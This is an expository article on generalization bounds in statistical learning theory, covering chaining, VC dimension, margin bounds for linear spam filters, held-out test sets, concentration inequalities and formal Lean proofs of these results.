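The formula looks different when distances are not divided by √n. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) has 4α/√n plus 12/n times an integral from α to √n, and *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) uses the same expression in a bound for quantum neural networks. Rescaling ε by √n turns it into the formula above, with upper limit 1. Covering numbers computed with one definition of distance give wrong results in the formula for the other.

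### VC dimension and the missing logarithm

For the linear filters with ln N(ε) ≤ d ln(3/ε), we can let α tend to zero. Integrating up to 1, as the usual statement allows, gives

Rad_S ≤ 12√(d/n) ∫_0^1 √(ln(3/ε)) dε ≈ 17√(d/n).

Chaining removes the factor ln n. Halving the scale halves the length of the links but adds only d ln 2 to the logarithm of the covering number, so finer levels soon contribute a negligible amount. A single cover keeps the factor because it combines the covering number at a very fine scale with functions as large as 1.

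For 0–1 losses, the number of parameters need not determine the covering numbers, and the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension takes its place. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Filters that flag every message scoring at or above a threshold have VC dimension 1, because they can label any one message either way but cannot flag the lower-scoring of two messages without also flagging the higher-scoring one. Linear filters on ten features have VC dimension 11, and the class of all lookup tables has infinite VC dimension.

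The counting result used earlier for linear filters limits any class of VC dimension d to (en/d)^d loss patterns, so Massart's lemma alone gives a bound of order √(d ln(n/d)/n). A theorem of Haussler bounds the covering numbers without reference to n. In the form that Szepesvári (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Machine Learning*, uses,

ln N(ε) ≤ 1 + ln(d + 1) + d ln(2e/ε²).

Thresholds show why the size of a cover need not depend on n. On messages with distinct scores, two thresholds with k messages between them are at distance √(k/n), so one threshold is within ε of every threshold up to about ε²n messages away on either side. About 1/(2ε²) thresholds therefore cover the whole class, whether the sample has ten thousand messages or ten million. A larger sample adds more patterns, but they lie close to existing ones.

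Putting Haussler's bound into Dudley's integral gives a complexity of order √(d/n). Bartlett and Mendelson derive the result in the same way, and open their paper with the resulting guarantee that the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most c√(d/n), for some absolute constant c. In the printed theorem, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but δ does not appear in the bound. No single constant can work for every δ, so the bound also needs the confidence term √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

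In general, no bound can have a better dependence on d and n than the one chaining gives, though the constant might be improved. Suppose the sample consists of d messages that the class shatters, each repeated n/d times. The signs of each message's copies have a sum of typical size √(n/d), and some filter has loss 1 exactly on the messages whose sum is positive. Averaging over the signs gives Rad_S ≈ √(d/(2πn)), or about 0.40√(d/n).

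### Testing the constants

In the example of linear filters with a 1-Lipschitz loss, with d = 10 and n = 100,000, the usual form of Dudley's bound gives 17√(d/n) = 0.17. One cover at ε = 0.01 gives 0.01 + 0.034, or about 0.044. Dudley's bound is almost four times as large, even though it has the better rate. More data would not reverse this in practice, because the single cover with its best ε gives the smaller bound until n exceeds 10^120.

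Kakade's example shows the same thing. With covering numbers (1/ε)^k, one cover gives 2√(k ln n/n), and chaining with Dudley's integral gives 6√π·√(k/n), or about 10.6√(k/n). The second bound, which Kakade calls sharper, is smaller only when n exceeds 1.9 × 10^12. This threshold would be even higher if Kakade had not rounded up the single-cover bound.

Most of the excess comes from the way the proof chooses its links and scales, and we can avoid it. First subtract 1/2 from every loss, which does not change Rad_S but reduces D from 1 to 1/2. Then build the chain from the fine end. Let c_N(f) be the nearest member of the finest cover, as before, but choose each coarser approximation as the member of T_{j−1} nearest to c_j(f) instead of to f. Each member of T_j then has only one link, so there are N(ε_j) links and not N(ε_j)². If the covers consist of functions in the class, each link has length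 at most ε_{j−1}. Massart's lemma now gives

Rad_S ≤ ε_N + Σ_{j=1}^{N} ε_{j−1} √(2 ln N(ε_j)/n),

for any decreasing sequence of scales that starts at ε_0 = 1/2. The cover from the volume argument qualifies, because its weight vectors all belong to permitted filters.

The scales don't have to halve. If each scale is a tenth of the previous one, they are 0.5, 0.05, 0.005 and so on. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the first link contributes 0.0143, the second 0.0018 and all the others together 0.0002. The total is 0.016, or 1.63√(d/n). This bound is smaller than the best one from a single cover whenever the sample has more than about 17 examples per dimension.

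| Method, for d = 10 and n = 100,000 | Bound on Rad_S |
|---|---|
| Dudley's integral up to 1 | 0.170 |
| Dudley's integral up to 1/2 | 0.099 |
| One cover, ε = 0.01 | 0.044 |
| One cover, best ε | 0.040 |
| One cover, best ε, centred losses | 0.021 |
| Chain with tenfold scales, centred losses | 0.016 |
| Direct calculation for linear scores | 0.010 |

The last row uses the contraction lemma and the closed form for linear scores, which give exactly √(d/n) here. A class with such a closed form does not need a cover.

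The same sum improves the bound for threshold filters with 10,000 messages. At distance 0.05, one threshold covers itself and the 25 on each side, so 197 thresholds cover all 10,001. The links from zero to these thresholds contribute 0.0163. The links from these thresholds to the individual patterns have length at most 0.05 and contribute 0.0021. Doubling the total gives a complexity term of 0.037, compared with 0.043 from Massart's lemma alone and a true value of 0.016.

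For linear filters on ten features, Haussler's bound is too loose to help with 10,000 messages. At ε = 0.05 it bounds ln N(ε) by 88.0, but the logarithm of the number of all patterns is at most 85.9. With a million messages, the two bounds are 88.0 and 136.6, so an intermediate cover lowers the complexity term from 0.0165 to 0.0149. The textbook integral is far worse in both cases. With 10,000 messages, integrating Haussler's bound up to 1/2 gives a complexity term of 0.91, which is almost vacuous.

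### Chaining the average or chaining the tails

These results all bound the average gap. To get a bound that holds with high probability, one usually doubles the bound on Rad_S and adds McDiarmid's confidence term. That term has its smaller form, B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), if the bounds on the covering numbers hold for every possible sample, as Haussler's do.

It is also possible to chain probabilities instead of averages. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kolmogorov's chaining method. Dudley's entropy integral* does this for signed averages on a fixed sample. At level j, where the links have length of order 2^(−j), a given link exceeds

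2^(7/2) · 2^(−j) √(ln|T_j|/n) + 2^(5/2) · 2^(−j) √(u/n)

with so small a probability that, even after a union bound over the whole level, the chance of any failure there is at most e^(−u)/|T_j|². Levels at which the cover does not change contribute nothing, so the relevant covers have at least 2, 3, 4, ... members. The failure probabilities therefore add up to at most (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...)e^(−u), or 0.65e^(−u).

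If no link fails, the first parts add up to an entropy integral and the second parts to a geometric series. A function f close to zero has no links at the coarse levels, so its series starts at a finer level and the deviation is at most 2^(7/2)‖f‖√(u/n). Each function has a confidence term proportional to its norm, whereas McDiarmid's inequality, applied to the supremum over the class, gives every function the same term.

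With u = ln(1/δ), the new term is 11.3‖f‖√(ln(1/δ)/n), while McDiarmid's inequality gives 0.71√(ln(1/δ)/n) for B = 1. The new term is smaller only if ‖f‖ is below 1/16, which for 0–1 loss means a training loss below 0.4%. Converting the bound on signed averages into a bound on the gap between expected and training loss adds further constants. A later MIT OpenCourseWare lecture has a bound of this kind with a factor of 2^(9/2) before the integral.

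Dirksen (2015), in *Tail bounds via generic chaining*, proves a general theorem in which the diameter of the class determines the confidence term. Let X_h be random quantities, one for each model, and let ρ be a distance such that |X_h − X_h′| ≥ uρ(h, h′) has probability at most 2 exp(−u²) for every u ≥ 0. Then for a fixed model h_0 and every u ≥ 1,

P(sup_h |X_h − X_{h_0}| ≥ √e(Cγ + uKΔ)) ≤ exp(−u²/2),

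where Δ is the largest distance between two models and γ is a measure of complexity that never exceeds a constant times Dudley's integral. Dirksen estimates that C is at most 86 and K at most 9, without trying to optimise them, and adds that the method cannot give the best constants because it loses something whenever it passes between moments and tails.

When all the models in a class are similar, both Dirksen's theorem and McDiarmid's inequality can use that similarity, but McDiarmid's inequality gives a smaller confidence term. Suppose that the losses of any two filters differ by at most r on every message, and let X_h be the gap R(h) − R̂_S(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, the diameter Δ is at most r√(2/n), so Dirksen's confidence term is about 30r√(ln(1/δ)/n). For McDiarmid's inequality, the difference between the losses of h and h_0 lies in [−r, r], so changing one example changes the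 supremum of |X_h − X_{h_0}| by at most 2r/n, and the margin is r√(2 ln(1/δ)/n). For r = 0.1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.0024, while Dirksen's term is 0.051. Both methods also need Hoeffding's inequality, with the full loss range, to bound the gap for h_0 itself.

Bounding the average and adding McDiarmid's term is therefore the better way to compute a numerical bound when examples are independent and losses have a known range. Chaining the tails is useful where McDiarmid's inequality does not apply, because it requires only a tail bound for the difference between any two models. The losses can be unbounded if their differences have sub-Gaussian tails, and the examples can depend on each other. Dirksen uses the theorem to extend Azuma's inequality from one martingale to a family of martingales, with distances that depend on the largest possible differences between their increments.

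### Richer classes

Classes without a finite dimension can have covering numbers that grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε. One example is the class of all functions on the unit interval with values in [0, 1] and slope at most 1. To cover it, we divide the interval into about 1/ε pieces and round each function to a multiple of ε on each piece. The rounded value changes by at most a step or so from one piece to the next, which leaves a fixed number of choices per piece, so ln N(ε) is of order 1/ε. With k features there are about ε^(−k) pieces, and ln N(ε) is of order ε^(−k).

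Suppose ln N(ε) = ε^(−p), so the integrand in Dudley's bound is ε^(−p/2). For p < 2, its integral down to zero is finite, and the complexity is of order 1/√n, as for a class of finite dimension. For p ≥ 2, the integral down to zero is infinite, so we need the cut-off α. For p = 2, setting α = 1/√n gives a bound of order (ln n)/√n. For p > 2, the integral from α is of order α^(1−p/2), and setting α = n^(−1/p) makes both parts of the bound of order n^(−1/p).

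| ln N(ε) | Rate from one cover | Rate from chaining |
|---|---|---|
| ε^(−1) | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) |
| ε^(−2) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) ln n |
| ε^(−4) | n^(−1/6) | n^(−1/4) |

The *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* derives these rates, except that for p = 2 it gives √(ln n/n), which is too small by a factor of √(ln n). In general, using one cover gives a rate of n^(−1/(p+2)). For p = 4, halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples with one cover and 16 times as many with chaining.

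Chaining's better exponent can outweigh its larger constant at realistic sample sizes. For non-decreasing functions with values in [−1, 1], Kakade bounds N(ε) by n^(1/ε), because recording where the function crosses each of 1/ε levels is enough. A single cover then gives a bound of order (ln n/n)^(1/3), and chaining gives one of order √(ln n/n). With the usual constants, the chaining bound is 24√(ln n/n), which becomes smaller than the single-cover bound at about 17 million examples. With 10,000 examples, the chaining bound is 0.73 and the single-cover bound is 0.23.

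Some classes attain the slower rate for p > 2, so it is not a defect of the method. Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher Averages and Phase Transitions in Glivenko–Cantelli Classes*, studies classes through their fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. At scale ε, it is the largest number of points, each with a reference level, such that for every subset some function lies at least ε above the levels on the subset and at least ε below them on the remaining points. If this dimension grows as ε^(−p) with p < 2, the complexity is of order 1/√n on every sample. When p > 2, it can be as large as order n^(−1/p), and Mendelson shows that some samples attain this rate if the dimension does grow that fast. Bartlett and Mendelson restate the upper bounds for a closely related complexity that uses normal variables in place of random signs, with an additional factor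 of ln² n at p = 2.

For functions of ten features with slope at most 1, p is 10, so the worst-case gap shrinks only as n^(−1/10), and halving it takes 1,024 times as many examples. McDiarmid's confidence term still falls as 1/√n, so with enough data nearly all of the bound comes from the complexity term.

### Generic chaining

Dudley's bound can be too large even in its dependence on n, because it allows for the longest link at every level. A function with a long link at one level may have short links at all the others, in which case no single chain is as long as the sum suggests. Talagrand's generic chaining removes this excess. It fixes the sizes of the approximating sets, with one function in T_0 and at most 2^(2^k) in T_k, and then chooses the sets to minimise

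γ = sup_f Σ_k 2^(k/2) ‖f − T_k‖,

where ‖f − T_k‖ is the distance from f to the nearest member of T_k. Up to a constant, Dudley's integral is the same expression with a separate supremum inside the sum for each k.

Dudley's integral can exceed the expected maximum it bounds by an arbitrarily large factor. Let g_1, g_2, ... be independent standard normal variables, and divide each g_k by √(1 + ln k). The expected maximum of the first m scaled variables stays bounded as m grows, because the later ones shrink fast enough to offset their number. Dudley's integral grows in proportion to ln ln m, because it adds up the largest possible links from every scale as if a single variable had them all. This growth is slow, since ln ln m is only 2.6 for a million variables.

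As Dirksen recounts, Talagrand proved that for families of normal variables γ equals the expected supremum up to constant factors, so no other measure of complexity can improve on it by more than a constant. Bounding γ requires finding good sets T_k, which is usually harder than bounding covering numbers. For classes of finite VC dimension, Dudley's integral already has the right order, so generic chaining can improve only the constant, and with Dirksen's constant of 86 before γ, generic chaining would make the computed bound larger.

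## Computing a complete bound and checking its conditions

We can now use the complexity and confidence terms to compute a guarantee for an actual filter. The arithmetic is short, and most mistakes come from applying the bound when its conditions don't hold.

### A linear filter trained on 100,000 messages

Let the filter compute a score w·x, where the weights have norm at most W = 1 and every message has a feature vector of norm at most X = 1. Labels are 1 and −1, the loss is the ramp loss at margin γ = 0.1, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05. The scores have Rademacher complexity at most WX/√n, or 0.0032. The ramp loss is Lipschitz with constant 1/γ = 10, so by the contraction lemma the losses have complexity at most 0.032. Symmetrization doubles this to 0.063. The loss range is 1, so the confidence term is √(ln 20/200,000), or 0.004. With probability at least 1 − δ, every filter in the class therefore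 satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + 2WX/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

IISc's *Margin based generalization bounds*, lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, contain the same formula.

If the training loss is 0.05, the expected ramp loss is at most 0.117, so the filter mislabels at most 11.7% of new messages. The training loss here is the average ramp loss, which is usually larger than the share of errors. For example, suppose the filter mislabels 2% of the training messages and classifies another 6% correctly with margins spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The errors contribute 0.02 to the training loss, and the correct classifications with small margins contribute 0.03.

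| Change | Complexity term | Confidence term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0632 | 0.0039 | 0.0671 |
| δ = 10⁻⁶ | 0.0632 | 0.0083 | 0.0716 |
| n = 10,000 | 0.2000 | 0.0122 | 0.2122 |
| n = 1,000,000 | 0.0200 | 0.0012 | 0.0212 |
| γ = 0.05 | 0.1265 | 0.0039 | 0.1304 |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.0316 | 0.0039 | 0.0355 |

Lowering δ from 0.05 to 10⁻⁶ raises the number of messages needed to bring the sum down to 0.01 only from 4.5 million to 5.1 million. Halving the margin to 0.05 doubles the complexity and raises the number needed at the original δ from 4.5 million to 17 million.

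A larger margin γ reduces the complexity term but increases the training loss. Suppose that in the example above the margins continue at the same density up to 0.5, with 6% of the messages in each interval of length 0.1. The training loss is then 0.02 + 0.3γ. The guarantee is 0.165 at γ = 0.05, 0.117 at γ = 0.1 and 0.187 at γ = 0.5. Its minimum is 0.111, near γ = 0.145.

We can also relax the limit X on the norm of the messages. Sutherland notes that the expected complexity of the scores is at most W√(E‖x‖²/n), which depends on the average squared norm rather than the largest norm. If that average is 0.25, the complexity term falls to 0.032. The confidence term stays the same because the ramp loss lies in [0, 1] however large the norm of a message is.

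IISc explains why a bound that does not depend on the number of features is consistent with known lower bounds, which show that every learning algorithm does badly on some distribution when there are many features and few examples. On such a distribution, the training ramp loss is large even at a small margin, so the bound gives only a weak guarantee.

### The model with the lowest training loss

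The guarantee above covers every filter in the class. If training returns the model ĥ with the lowest training loss, we can also compare it with h*, the model in H with the lowest expected loss. Recall that

R(ĥ) ≤ R(h*) + Φ(S) + (R̂_S(h*) − R(h*)),

and that giving Φ(S) and the bracket a failure probability of δ/2 each produces two equal margins. Since symmetrization bounds the average of Φ(S), with probability at least 1 − δ,

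R(ĥ) ≤ R(h*) + 2·(Rademacher complexity) + 2B√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

In the worked case, the excess is at most 0.063 + 0.009 = 0.072. Applying McDiarmid's inequality only once, as described earlier, reduces this bound to 0.071. Averaged over samples, the excess is at most 0.063, because the bracketed term has mean zero.

This bound doesn't contain the training loss, so one can compute it before collecting any data and use it to plan the sample size. It doesn't show whether h* is any good. It also compares only ramp losses, and another filter in the class may make far fewer errors than h* but with tiny margins.

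The University of British Columbia's notes on a finite class of N models divide δ equally among N + 1 events, one for each model's gap and one for the bracket. The excess is then at most B√(2 ln((N + 1)/δ)/n), which is 0.045 for a thousand filters and 10,000 messages.

The excess-loss bound requires training to reach the minimum training loss. If training stops τ above that minimum, the bound increases by τ. The ramp loss is not convex and is hard to minimise, so support vector machines minimise the hinge loss instead. The hinge loss at margin γ is max(0, 1 − u/γ), where u is the margin of the example. It is convex and has the same Lipschitz constant as the ramp loss, but for scores between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.1 it ranges from 0 to 11. With B = 11, the bound on the excess hinge loss is 0.158.

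None of this affects the guarantee of 0.117. It still applies if someone trains with the hinge loss, stops early, and then computes the average ramp loss of the resulting filter, as long as the filter's weights have norm at most 1.

### Dividing δ among classes and margins

The calculation assumed that W and γ were fixed before anyone saw the sample. Training first and then setting W to the length of the learned weight vector breaks this assumption and invalidates the guarantee. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford explain why, and how to repair the guarantee with a bound that holds for a sequence of norm limits at once.

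Let H_1, H_2, ... be classes fixed in advance, each containing the one before, and give class k a share p_k of the failure probability, where the shares add up to at most 1. The bound for class k fails with probability at most p_kδ, so by the union bound all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. One may therefore choose the class after seeing the sample. Sutherland (2024), in *Nonuniform Learning*, uses p_k = 6/(π²k²), which gives

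R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + 2·(Rademacher complexity of H_k) + B√(ln(π²k²/(6δ))/(2n))

for every k and every h in H_k.

Suppose the norm limits are 1, 2, 4 and so on. In the worked case, the confidence term is 0.0042 for the first class, 0.0049 for the second and only 0.0093 for the thousandth. The complexity term doubles at every step, from 0.063 to 0.126 to 0.253, so using a richer class increases the bound far more than allowing a choice of class does.

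Structural risk minimisation chooses the model for which the right side of this bound is smallest. If the best filter of norm at most 1 has a training loss of 0.05 and the best of norm at most 2 has 0.03, the bounds on their expected losses are 0.117 and 0.161, so the method chooses the first filter. But the second could well have the lower expected loss, because the bound overstates the gap, and more so for the richer class. Sutherland warns that minimising a conservative bound favours models that are too simple, and recommends using a validation set in practice. Bartlett and Mendelson observe that how well the method works depends on how closely the bounds match the true errors.

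The same division works for margins. Sutherland (2025), in *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, proves a bound that holds for all γ in (0, r] at once:

R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + (4/γ)·(Rademacher complexity of the scores) + √(ln log₂(2r/γ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Here R(h) is the probability of error and R̂_S(h) is the average ramp loss at margin γ. With r = 1 and γ = 0.1, the terms after the training loss add up to 0.135, twice the 0.067 for a margin fixed in advance. Most of this increase comes from rounding γ. The proof applies the basic bound only at the margins r/2, r/4, r/8 and so on, and rounds γ down to the nearest of them. This can almost halve the margin, so the bound has a 4 where the fixed-margin bound has a 2. Dividing δ among these margins adds little.

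A finer list of margins avoids most of the loss. With the twenty margins 0.05, 0.10, ..., 1.00, each assigned a failure probability of δ/20, the confidence term rises from 0.0039 to 0.0055 and the complexity terms stay the same. In the example with evenly spread margins, choosing γ = 0.15 after training now gives a guarantee of 0.113, which is better than the 0.117 from committing to γ = 0.1 before training. Linear filters don't require dividing δ among norms as well, because the bound depends on W and γ only through the ratio W/γ.

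### Comparison with a held-out set

Now suppose we keep 10,000 messages out of training. The trained filter doesn't depend on them, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed model applies, with a margin of 0.0122 at δ = 0.05 and no complexity term. We can also use the 0–1 loss directly, so if the filter mislabels 2% of the held-out messages, its error probability is at most 3.2%, compared with 11.7% from the training-set bound. The training-set bound would need three million messages to reach a margin of 0.0122.

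Held-out messages can't be used for training, but accounting for this hardly changes the comparison. With a fifth of n messages held out, the held-out bound adds 2.74/√n to the measured loss at δ = 0.05. The training-set bound uses all n messages and adds (2WX/γ + 1.22)/√n, which is smaller only if WX/γ is below 0.76. But no example's margin can exceed WX, so every ramp loss would then be at least 0.24. For linear filters, the training-set bound can therefore add less than the held-out bound only when the training loss is already large.

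The training-set bound is still useful for other purposes. It covers every model in the class, so one can compare and adjust models repeatedly on the same data. It also allows training on all the data, whereas a model retrained on the held-out messages loses its held-out guarantee. Finally, it shows that the ratio W/γ controls the gap, which a held-out error rate does not reveal.

A held-out set can also be used to choose among several trained models. The online chapter *Empirical risk minimization* applies the union bound to N classifiers and m test examples, with a two-sided margin of √(ln(2N/δ)/(2m)). An upper limit on the error needs only ln(N/δ) in place of ln(2N/δ), so the margin for twenty filters and 10,000 messages is 0.017. All twenty filters must be trained before anyone looks at the test results.

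Using a test set repeatedly breaks this condition. Suppose 1,001 filters label messages by coin tosses, and we test each on the same 10,000 messages. We reverse the answers of every filter that errs on more than half of them, then classify messages by majority vote. Each filter is now right on about 50.4% of the test messages and, by the normal approximation, the majority is right on about 60%. The formula for one fixed model would put the vote's error probability below 0.42, but on new messages it is still 0.5. We can't detect this mistake from the calculation, but we could by testing the vote on a fresh test set.

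If test results are reported coarsely, we can reuse a test set and still get a valid margin by counting the models that could be tested. Suppose the tester reports only whole percentages and each new model depends on the test set only through earlier reports. Each report has 101 possible values, so ten rounds can lead to at most 1 + 101 + ... + 101⁹ different models. Dividing δ equally among them gives a margin of 0.047, compared with 0.016 for ten models trained before testing.

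### The Lean theorem as a checklist

A proof assistant accepts a theorem only if every assumption is explicit, so a formal statement makes a good checklist. The main theorem of Sonoda and colleagues limits the absolute gap Ψ(S). The probability that Ψ(S) reaches twice the Rademacher complexity plus ε is at most exp(−ε²n/(2b²)), under these hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | In the worked case |
|---|---|
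| The examples are independent draws from one distribution | Depends on how someone collected the mail |
| The family of functions does not depend on the sample | W and γ are fixed in advance |
| Each function is measurable | The ramp loss varies continuously with the message |
| No function exceeds b in absolute value on any possible example | b = 1, or 1/2 after subtracting 1/2 from every loss |
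| The family is countable, or separable with continuous dependence on the parameters | Weight vectors with rational coordinates approximate all others |

Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses. It cannot check whether a particular stream of mail satisfies them.

The theorem does not yet give a fully machine-checked version of the worked bound. Sonoda and colleagues also prove in Lean that linear scores have complexity at most WX/√n, but getting from scores to ramp losses requires the contraction lemma, which they list among future extensions.

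### Classes and loss ranges taken from the data

The hypothesis about the family fails when someone chooses the features after looking at the labels. Suppose an analyst searches a million words for the ten that best separate spam from other mail, and rescales the resulting feature vectors to norm 1. The class of filters on those ten words then depends on the sample. A valid bound must divide δ among all the sets of ten words the search could have selected, about e^123 of them, which raises the confidence term in the worked case from 0.004 to 0.025. If the full vector of a million word features already has norm at most 1 and the analyst does not rescale, δ does not need to be divided, because every filter on ten of the words belongs to the class of linear filters on all of them.

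The bound b must hold for every possible example, so the largest loss in the sample may be far too small to use as b. Suppose that most losses lie in [0, 1] but one message in 50,000 causes a loss of 10,000. These rare messages add 0.2 to the expected loss. A sample of 10,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing none of them, and someone who then sets b = 1 will compute a confidence term of 0.012. For a single fixed model, the resulting limit on the expected loss would fail on roughly 80% of samples instead of at most 5%. Capping the loss at 1 makes the limit valid, but only for the expected value of the capped loss.

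### When the supremum has no probability

Countability matters because a probability is defined only for measurable events. The supremum over a countable family exceeds a number t exactly when at least one member does, so this event is a countable union of measurable events and is therefore measurable. The union may not be measurable if the family is uncountable.

For example, suppose all mail is ordinary, spam scores are uniform on [0, 1], and A is a set of scores so irregular that it has no length. Such sets exist by the axiom of choice. Suppose also that for each a in A, there is a filter that flags only messages with a score of exactly a. Every filter is measurable and has expected loss 0. But Ψ(S) is positive exactly when some message has a score in A, and that event has no probability, so it is meaningless to say that Ψ(S) is small with probability 95%.

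Sonoda and colleagues therefore start with countable families, for which Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contains a proof that suprema are measurable. They extend the result to continuous losses by replacing the full supremum with one over a countable set of parameters. The expected loss must also vary continuously with the parameters, because it is part of the gap. They prove this using the common bound b and an assumption called first countability, which Euclidean parameter spaces satisfy. They could not find this combination of conditions stated as a single result in standard textbooks.

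The 0–1 loss is not continuous in the parameters, so the extension does not apply to it directly. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) gives a different sufficient condition for classes of 0–1 classifiers: the classifier's answer is a measurable function of its parameters and the message together. The result assumes that the parameters and messages lie in the usual kinds of spaces and that the rule for the true labels is measurable. Under these conditions, the event that some classifier does much worse on the imaginary second sample than on the first differs from a Borel set, a member of the standard family of measurable sets, by at most a set of probability zero. The event therefore has a well-defined probability, and symmetrization is valid. The event itself may not be a Borel set, and Gupta constructs a class for which it is not. Gupta checked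 the main results in Lean.

In practice this condition rarely needs attention. A computer can store only filters with finite descriptions, and there are only countably many of those.

### Other formal proofs

Several groups published related formal proofs in 2025 and 2026. According to Sonoda and colleagues, in 2025 Affeldt and others proved Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities in the proof assistant Rocq, and Degenne added the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to Mathlib.

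The largest of these projects, *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026), has about 30,000 lines of Lean. It includes Dudley's integral for general sub-Gaussian families and a concentration inequality for functions of normal variables, and applies them to least-squares regression. People designed the proof strategies and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the proofs, in about 500 hours of supervised work. Sonoda and colleagues spent more than two years on their project, mostly writing proofs by hand.

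Zhang and colleagues criticise the earlier Lean theorem for controlling the gap over the whole class, which leads to loose rates. Their method covers only models close to the best one. The criticism is fair for the excess-loss bound, since a model far from the best matters little if training is unlikely to return it. It is weaker for the guarantee of 0.117, which is meant to cover every filter in the class.

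A formal proof can still rest on an unproved assumption. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) includes a Lean proof of a lower bound on the excess loss of any learner that must choose among many labels. The proof explicitly assumes a lemma from outside, which states that a certain combinatorial object exists. Lean verifies such an object, a cycle of six elements, only for the case of two points, so the formal theorem is free of unproved assumptions only in that case.

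## Choosing another inequality when the range is large or infinite

McDiarmid's inequality uses only the range B of the losses. Its confidence term is therefore the same for filters that all err on 1% of messages as for filters that err on half of them, and it gives no bound when the loss has no upper limit. Other inequalities use the variance, tails or moments of the losses instead. Each needs an assumption that the training sample alone cannot confirm, and several have constants so large that McDiarmid's inequality gives a better bound wherever it applies.

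### Losses that are rarely large

In 1996 Talagrand proved an inequality for suprema of averages in which the variance does most of the work of the range. Bousquet's version of 2002 has small explicit constants. Let σ² now stand for the largest variance of any model's loss in H. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Φ(S) ≤ E Φ(S) + √(2(σ² + 2B E Φ(S)) ln(1/δ)/n) + B ln(1/δ)/(3n).

For one model fixed in advance, E Φ(S) is zero and the formula is Bernstein's inequality. For a class of models, the formula has the additional term 2B E Φ(S) because the largest gap can vary more than the gap of any single model.

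Let B = 1, σ² = 0.01, E Φ(S) = 0.001, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05. The last two terms of Bousquet's inequality add up to 0.0009, while McDiarmid's confidence term is 0.0039. About two million examples would be needed to bring McDiarmid's term down to 0.0009. The difference is greater if a few mistakes have a large loss. In the earlier example, blocking an ordinary message has a loss of 10 and letting spam through has a loss of 1. Suppose that every filter in the class makes the first mistake on at most 0.1% of messages and the second on at most 2%. The mean square of the loss is at most 0.12. With 10,000 messages, an average gap of 0.005 and the same δ, the last two terms of Bousquet's inequality add up to 0.0125, while McDiarmid's term is 0.122.

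A single poor filter in the class can remove this advantage, because σ² is the largest variance. Apart from the small last term, Bousquet's inequality is better only if σ² + 2B E Φ(S) is below B²/4, and a 0–1 loss that is wrong half the time already has variance 1/4. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, therefore advise against applying it to a whole class with only a trivial limit on the variance. They also combine it with symmetrization. For any α > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

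Φ(S) ≤ 2(1 + α) Rad_n + √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n) + B(1/3 + 1/α) ln(1/δ)/n.

This form is convenient in proofs because E Φ(S) no longer appears under the root. For computing a number, substituting 2 Rad_n for E Φ(S) in Bousquet's formula is better. The substitution is valid because the right side increases with E Φ(S). If 2 Rad_n is 0.001 in the first example, the substitution adds 0.0009 to the complexity term, while the form with the best α adds 0.0011.

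### Faster rates from local Rademacher complexity

The variance often shrinks along with the loss. A filter's 0–1 loss has variance at most R(h), so for one filter fixed in advance Bernstein's inequality gives

R(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + √(2R(h) ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

R(h) appears on both sides, so we solve for it. With a training loss of 0, this gives R(h) ≤ 2.62 ln(1/δ)/n, a bound that falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. For 10,000 messages and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.0008 at a training loss of 0 and 0.0029 at a training loss of 1%, compared with 0.0122 from Hoeffding's inequality.

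Local Rademacher complexity extends this idea to a class. The ordinary complexity includes models with large losses that training is unlikely to return, so its rate is usually no better than 1/√n. The local version includes only functions with a small mean square. Suppose every function f in the class satisfies E f² ≤ κ E f for some constant κ. Let ψ(r) be κ times the Rademacher complexity of all functions αf with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 and mean square at most r. Including the scaled-down functions ensures that ψ(r)/√r never increases as r grows, so ψ(r) = r has exactly one positive solution r*, unless ψ is zero everywhere.

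Bartlett and colleagues prove that for any fixed K > 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f with values in [a, b] satisfies

E f ≤ (K/(K − 1)) · (average of f on S) + 6K r*/κ + (11(b − a) + 5κK) ln(1/δ)/n.

The proof uses a level r and scales each function f with E f² > r by r/E f². After this step, every function has variance at most r, so Bousquet's inequality gives a small bound V on their largest gap. Before scaling, a function with E f² > r therefore has a gap of at most V E f²/r. If V ≤ r/(κK), this is at most E f²/(κK), and hence at most E f/K. Solving the resulting inequality for E f gives the factor K/(K − 1). The smallest r that satisfies the condition on V is of order r* + ln(1/δ)/n.

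For linear functions with d uncorrelated features of mean square 1, the complexity at level r is at most √(dr/n). With κ = 1, solving √(dr/n) = r gives r* = d/n. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, r* is 0.0001, while the bound on the complexity of the functions with mean square up to 1 is 0.01.

Any loss in [0, 1] satisfies the condition with κ = 1, because its square is never larger than the loss. But if the training loss is positive, the factor K/(K − 1) increases its contribution to the bound. If the training loss is L and the remaining terms are Ks, the K that minimizes the bound gives L + 2√(Ls) + s. When s is of order 1/n, the margin over L is of order 1/n only if L is also close to zero. At a training loss of 3%, the margin is again of order 1/√n.

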